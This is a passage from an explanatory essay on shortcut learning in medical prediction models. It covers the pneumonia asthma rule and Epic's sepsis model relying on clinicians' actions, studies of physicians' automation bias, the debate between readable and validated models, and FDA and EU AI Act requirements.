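of the edited pictures. For p = 0.95 and r = 0.90, that is about 6%. With no cue left over, it is 50%. The formula comes from the linear model, so the figures are only a rough guide for CFKD, but they suggest that an expert's errors do most harm while other strong cues remain.

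A network may also switch to another cue when the one it learns fastest is removed. Gradient starvation gives a reason to expect this, since training can then continue on the next fastest feature, which may be another shortcut. Medical images usually contain another one, as with the COVID-19 films cropped to the lungs and the photoacoustic images corrected for known faults. But those experiments don't show a single model switching cues.

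Most correction studies wouldn't detect a model switching from one cue to another, because they test for only one. Delzer and Bender count a model as improved if it stops relying on the colour of the slide, even if it now relies on the black bar. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes the same criticism of the field in general.

### Repair or better data?

The steady results of the Henry Ford network for COVID-19 suggest that careful data collection can prevent much of the problem without special correction. No study described here compares correcting a network with collecting better data using equal resources. The chest-drain experiment comes closest, and there a penalty on the right directions worked about as well as training on balanced data.

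Better data can deal with cues that nobody has thought of. If sick and healthy patients go through the same scanner in the same weeks, the lettering, contrast, sensor faults and software version all lose their link with the disease at once, whereas a correction has to deal with each of them separately. Müller and Berens cite evidence that careful selection can improve performance on outside data even when it leaves fewer images to train on.

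Collecting more data can't remove every correlation, though. A hospital can't scan patients on a machine it no longer owns, or separate BRAF mutations from MSI. But it can look for exceptions. For collapsed lungs, many of the missing images may already be in the archive, as films taken before the doctor inserted the drain. For BRAF, the exceptions are slides from patients who have the mutation without MSI, or MSI without the mutation. A few hundred such cases would allow simple rebalancing and make the choice between models depend much less on chance. A developer who repairs an existing model instead still needs some of these cases to check whether the repair has worked.

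## What should be known about a model before it is used on patients?

In the mid-1990s, Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a project at several institutions to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients.

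### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the decision. The researchers had also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher. "Asthma means low risk" is therefore a shortcut that works only while asthma patients get intensive care, and a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away.

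The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned this rule too, which is reasonable since logistic regression had also learned it, but nobody saw the rule inside the network. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

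Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They trained a GA2M (a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions), which computes

log-odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one fact, such as the patient's age, and each fⱼₖ depends on a pair. A doctor can look at the asthma term by itself, see that it lowers the predicted risk, and set it to zero or redraw it without changing the other terms. A neural network's units combine asthma with the other 45 facts, so the network has no separate asthma term to inspect.

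The GA2M had learned the asthma pattern and two similar ones that the original project had missed. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care.

Even in a neural network, a developer could have detected the asthma rule by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 named inputs, a computer can run this test on every input and on all 1,035 pairs. Developers can't test a chest X-ray model this exhaustively, because an X-ray has no such list of named inputs.

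Whether the rule needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model correct without that repair for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to choose that care.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the staff

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a proprietary logistic regression, not a deep network, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has been given antibiotics.

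Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65. At the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and others had measured 0.63 in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases in the Michigan study, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's objection that the study had set the alert threshold too low. A low threshold causes more false alarms, but it can't explain the many missed cases or the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

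The disagreement more likely comes from how sepsis was defined. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria, whereas Epic based its definition on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A model trained on a treatment-based definition learns partly to predict what doctors will do.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model could warn doctors before they suspected sepsis. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score before a cutoff time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood test for lactate as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

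| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the staff acted, the model was no better than guessing. Only 5% of its alerts were correct, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Even the middle row of the table therefore gives the model credit for many patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

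Part of the drop occurs because any model has less information early in a stay. To estimate how large that part was, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, without the doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the same two moments, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference suggests that Epic's model relied on the staff's actions, though it does not measure that reliance exactly.

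A deep network trained on the same records could learn the same shortcut, because an antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis regardless of the type of model. Chest drains gave X-ray networks a similar cue for a collapsed lung. Epic's model shows that using a simple type of model is not enough to prevent the problem. It was a logistic regression, which is easy to read if its weights are public, but this one was proprietary. Kamran and colleagues published their test six years after the model's release.

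In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and can be tuned by hospitals on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before clinicians acted. A developer can therefore do much better on this test, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

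The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so one hospital's setting could be badly wrong at another. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If an alert led a doctor to order both, the prediction could also count as correct partly because of the alert.

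### Is there evidence of harm?

None of these studies shows that a shortcut injured a patient. Doctors never used the pneumonia network. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could tire staff or lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and that patients whose cases are missed could get treatment too late, but they measured accuracy, not these harms. Wong and colleagues did not measure the new version's effect on patient outcomes either.

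An Epic spokesperson said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the first version. This is possible even if the model mostly reflected what staff already suspected, since an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion may still get colleagues to act faster. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner with the model.

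The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety, because when a model fails to warn about a patient, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. To find out whether the model contributed, researchers would need to compare similar patients treated with and without it.

### Would a doctor notice?

Hospitals generally expect doctors to overrule a model that is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the treatment was no more effective in one half than in the other.

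In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so it was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, in percentage points.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
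|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Treatment works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Treatment is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Treatment is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after seeing the results. Their choices partly explain why they kept believing them. In the first experiment, they treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only about three untreated patients in that group, too few to learn how many recover without treatment. But a shortage of untreated patients can't fully explain the second experiment, where they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated a useless treatment at 47.

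Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Real doctors know something about the disease and the patient, but these physicians had little besides the label to go on, so trusting it at first was sensible. The experiments also had no group without AI labels, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that compared physicians who received correct advice from a language model with physicians who received flawed advice. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The trial had only 44 participants, but all had been trained to use AI.

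Doctors often get less feedback in clinical practice than Vinas and colleagues provided. A doctor who sends an asthma patient home may never learn how the patient fared, and can't see what would have happened in intensive care. A doctor's review is therefore a poor substitute for checking the model beforehand.

### Readable models or tested ones?

Researchers disagree about what that check should be. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should start with models that people can read. She points out that an explanation added to a black box afterwards can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also counts proprietary models as black boxes, so Epic's first sepsis model would be one despite its simple form. She denies that readable models have to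 be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts.

The pneumonia data support her on accuracy. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. On the same data, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the GA2M came close to matching them. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it did as well as the best of the other methods they tried. But that model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully, and the researchers presented only the six most important for each of three patients.

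Reading a model shows what it uses, but the reader still has to work out why a pattern exists. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement, and that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact. Models that use X-rays are harder to read in the first place, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin favours image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a person still has to judge what the matching parts have in common.

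In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should not require an explanation of how a model works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium helps patients with bipolar disorder. They trust these drugs because studies show that the drugs work. Medicine has also had many convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. London argues that if doctors insist on an explanation, they may reject a more accurate model in favour of one whose explanation sounds right.

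Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agree with much of this in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model, but they doubt that doctors can use an explanation of a single prediction to decide whether to trust it. A plausible explanation may make a doctor less alert to a mistake. They ask instead for rigorous validation on a wide range of patients. Attribution maps agree poorly with the effects of hiding parts of an image, which supports their doubts.

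But a shortcut can also pass validation. DeGrave and colleagues found shortcut cues for COVID-19 that also worked on X-rays from other hospitals. The asthma rule would pass a test at any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care. Epic's first model scored 0.87 when the test included predictions made after doctors had acted.

### Is a model like a drug?

London's comparison with drugs depends on what kind of test a model has passed. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives the drug, so the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, including things nobody recorded. If clearly fewer patients die in the group that received the drug, the drug is the reason, whatever its mechanism.

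A **retrospective test** compares a model's predictions with labels in old records. Nobody acted on the predictions, so the test can't show what would happen if somebody did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they are sent home. If those in the old records received intensive care, a model that predicts a 5% risk of death is right about them. But in a randomised trial that compared usual care with following the model's advice, asthma patients in the model's group would be sent home because their predicted risk was low, and 20% of them would die.

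Such a trial would detect the harm only if someone analysed the asthma patients separately. Suppose 1,000 patients are treated with the model and 1,000 without it, and 100 in each group have asthma. The model's advice causes 15 extra deaths among the asthma patients, but it also lowers the death rate among the other 900 from 11% to 9%, which prevents 18 deaths. There would then be 101 deaths with the model and 104 without it, so the overall result would hide the harm to the asthma patients, just as average accuracy can hide errors on a small group.

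The trial would also reveal the danger by exposing patients to it. The CEHC project planned a clinical trial but left the neural network out for this reason. Drug developers reduce the risk with laboratory and animal studies before treating patients. For a model, counterfactual tests and a close look at the training data can serve a similar purpose.

A trial can also show that an accurate model makes no difference. Kelly and colleagues cite a randomised trial of software that automatically interpreted cardiotocographs, which record a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

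The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model moves to a new hospital, because a model's inputs depend on the local scanners, testing habits and treatment rules, while a drug's molecule is the same everywhere. A good trial result may no longer hold after the hospital buys a new machine or the developer retrains the model. Knowing what a model relies on helps predict where its trial result will still hold.

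London is therefore right that a model can earn trust without a full explanation, but the evidence has to come from a trial that measures what happens to patients. Accuracy on old records is not equivalent. Rudin's advice makes good sense for models with a few dozen named inputs, where a readable model may cost little or no accuracy. For X-rays and tissue slides, hospitals will probably have to combine trials with tests for particular cues. Before using any model, a hospital should be able to answer these questions:

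- What will staff do differently because of the prediction, and could that change the outcome the model predicts?
- How did the developers define the labels, and do any of the inputs reveal what staff already suspect?
- How accurate is the model on this hospital's own patients before staff have acted?
- How well does it do when a known cue and the disease occur separately, as in a collapsed lung without a drain?
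- Has anyone compared patients' outcomes with and without this version of the model?

### What do regulators require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses parts of this list in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It asks manufacturers to describe where their data came from and whether the data represent the intended patients, to keep test data separate from training data, and to report results for subgroups, such as men and women or different age groups. The guidance also covers what manufacturers should tell users about a model's limits and how they should monitor its performance after sale. These recommendations are not binding. Under other FDA guidance, a manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on future changes to a model and the tests that the changed model must pass.

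The European Union's AI Act is binding and classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for biases that could harm people. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and monitor the system in use. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices. Medical devices that contain AI must already comply with the EU's device rules, which require clinical evidence.

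The Act also requires human oversight and says that the people responsible should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The results of Vinas and colleagues give some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough, although the study did not test whether a warning would have helped the physicians.

Some rules do call for explanations. Under the AI Act, users must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. People can also request an explanation of AI's role in certain decisions about them, but only for uses the Act lists, so this right may cover emergency triage but not an ordinary X-ray device. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

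Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act specifically requires a manufacturer to show that a prediction depends on signs of the disease and not on something that merely accompanies it. The provisions on subgroups come closest, but a manufacturer could report separate results for men, women and every age group without testing the model on patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain.
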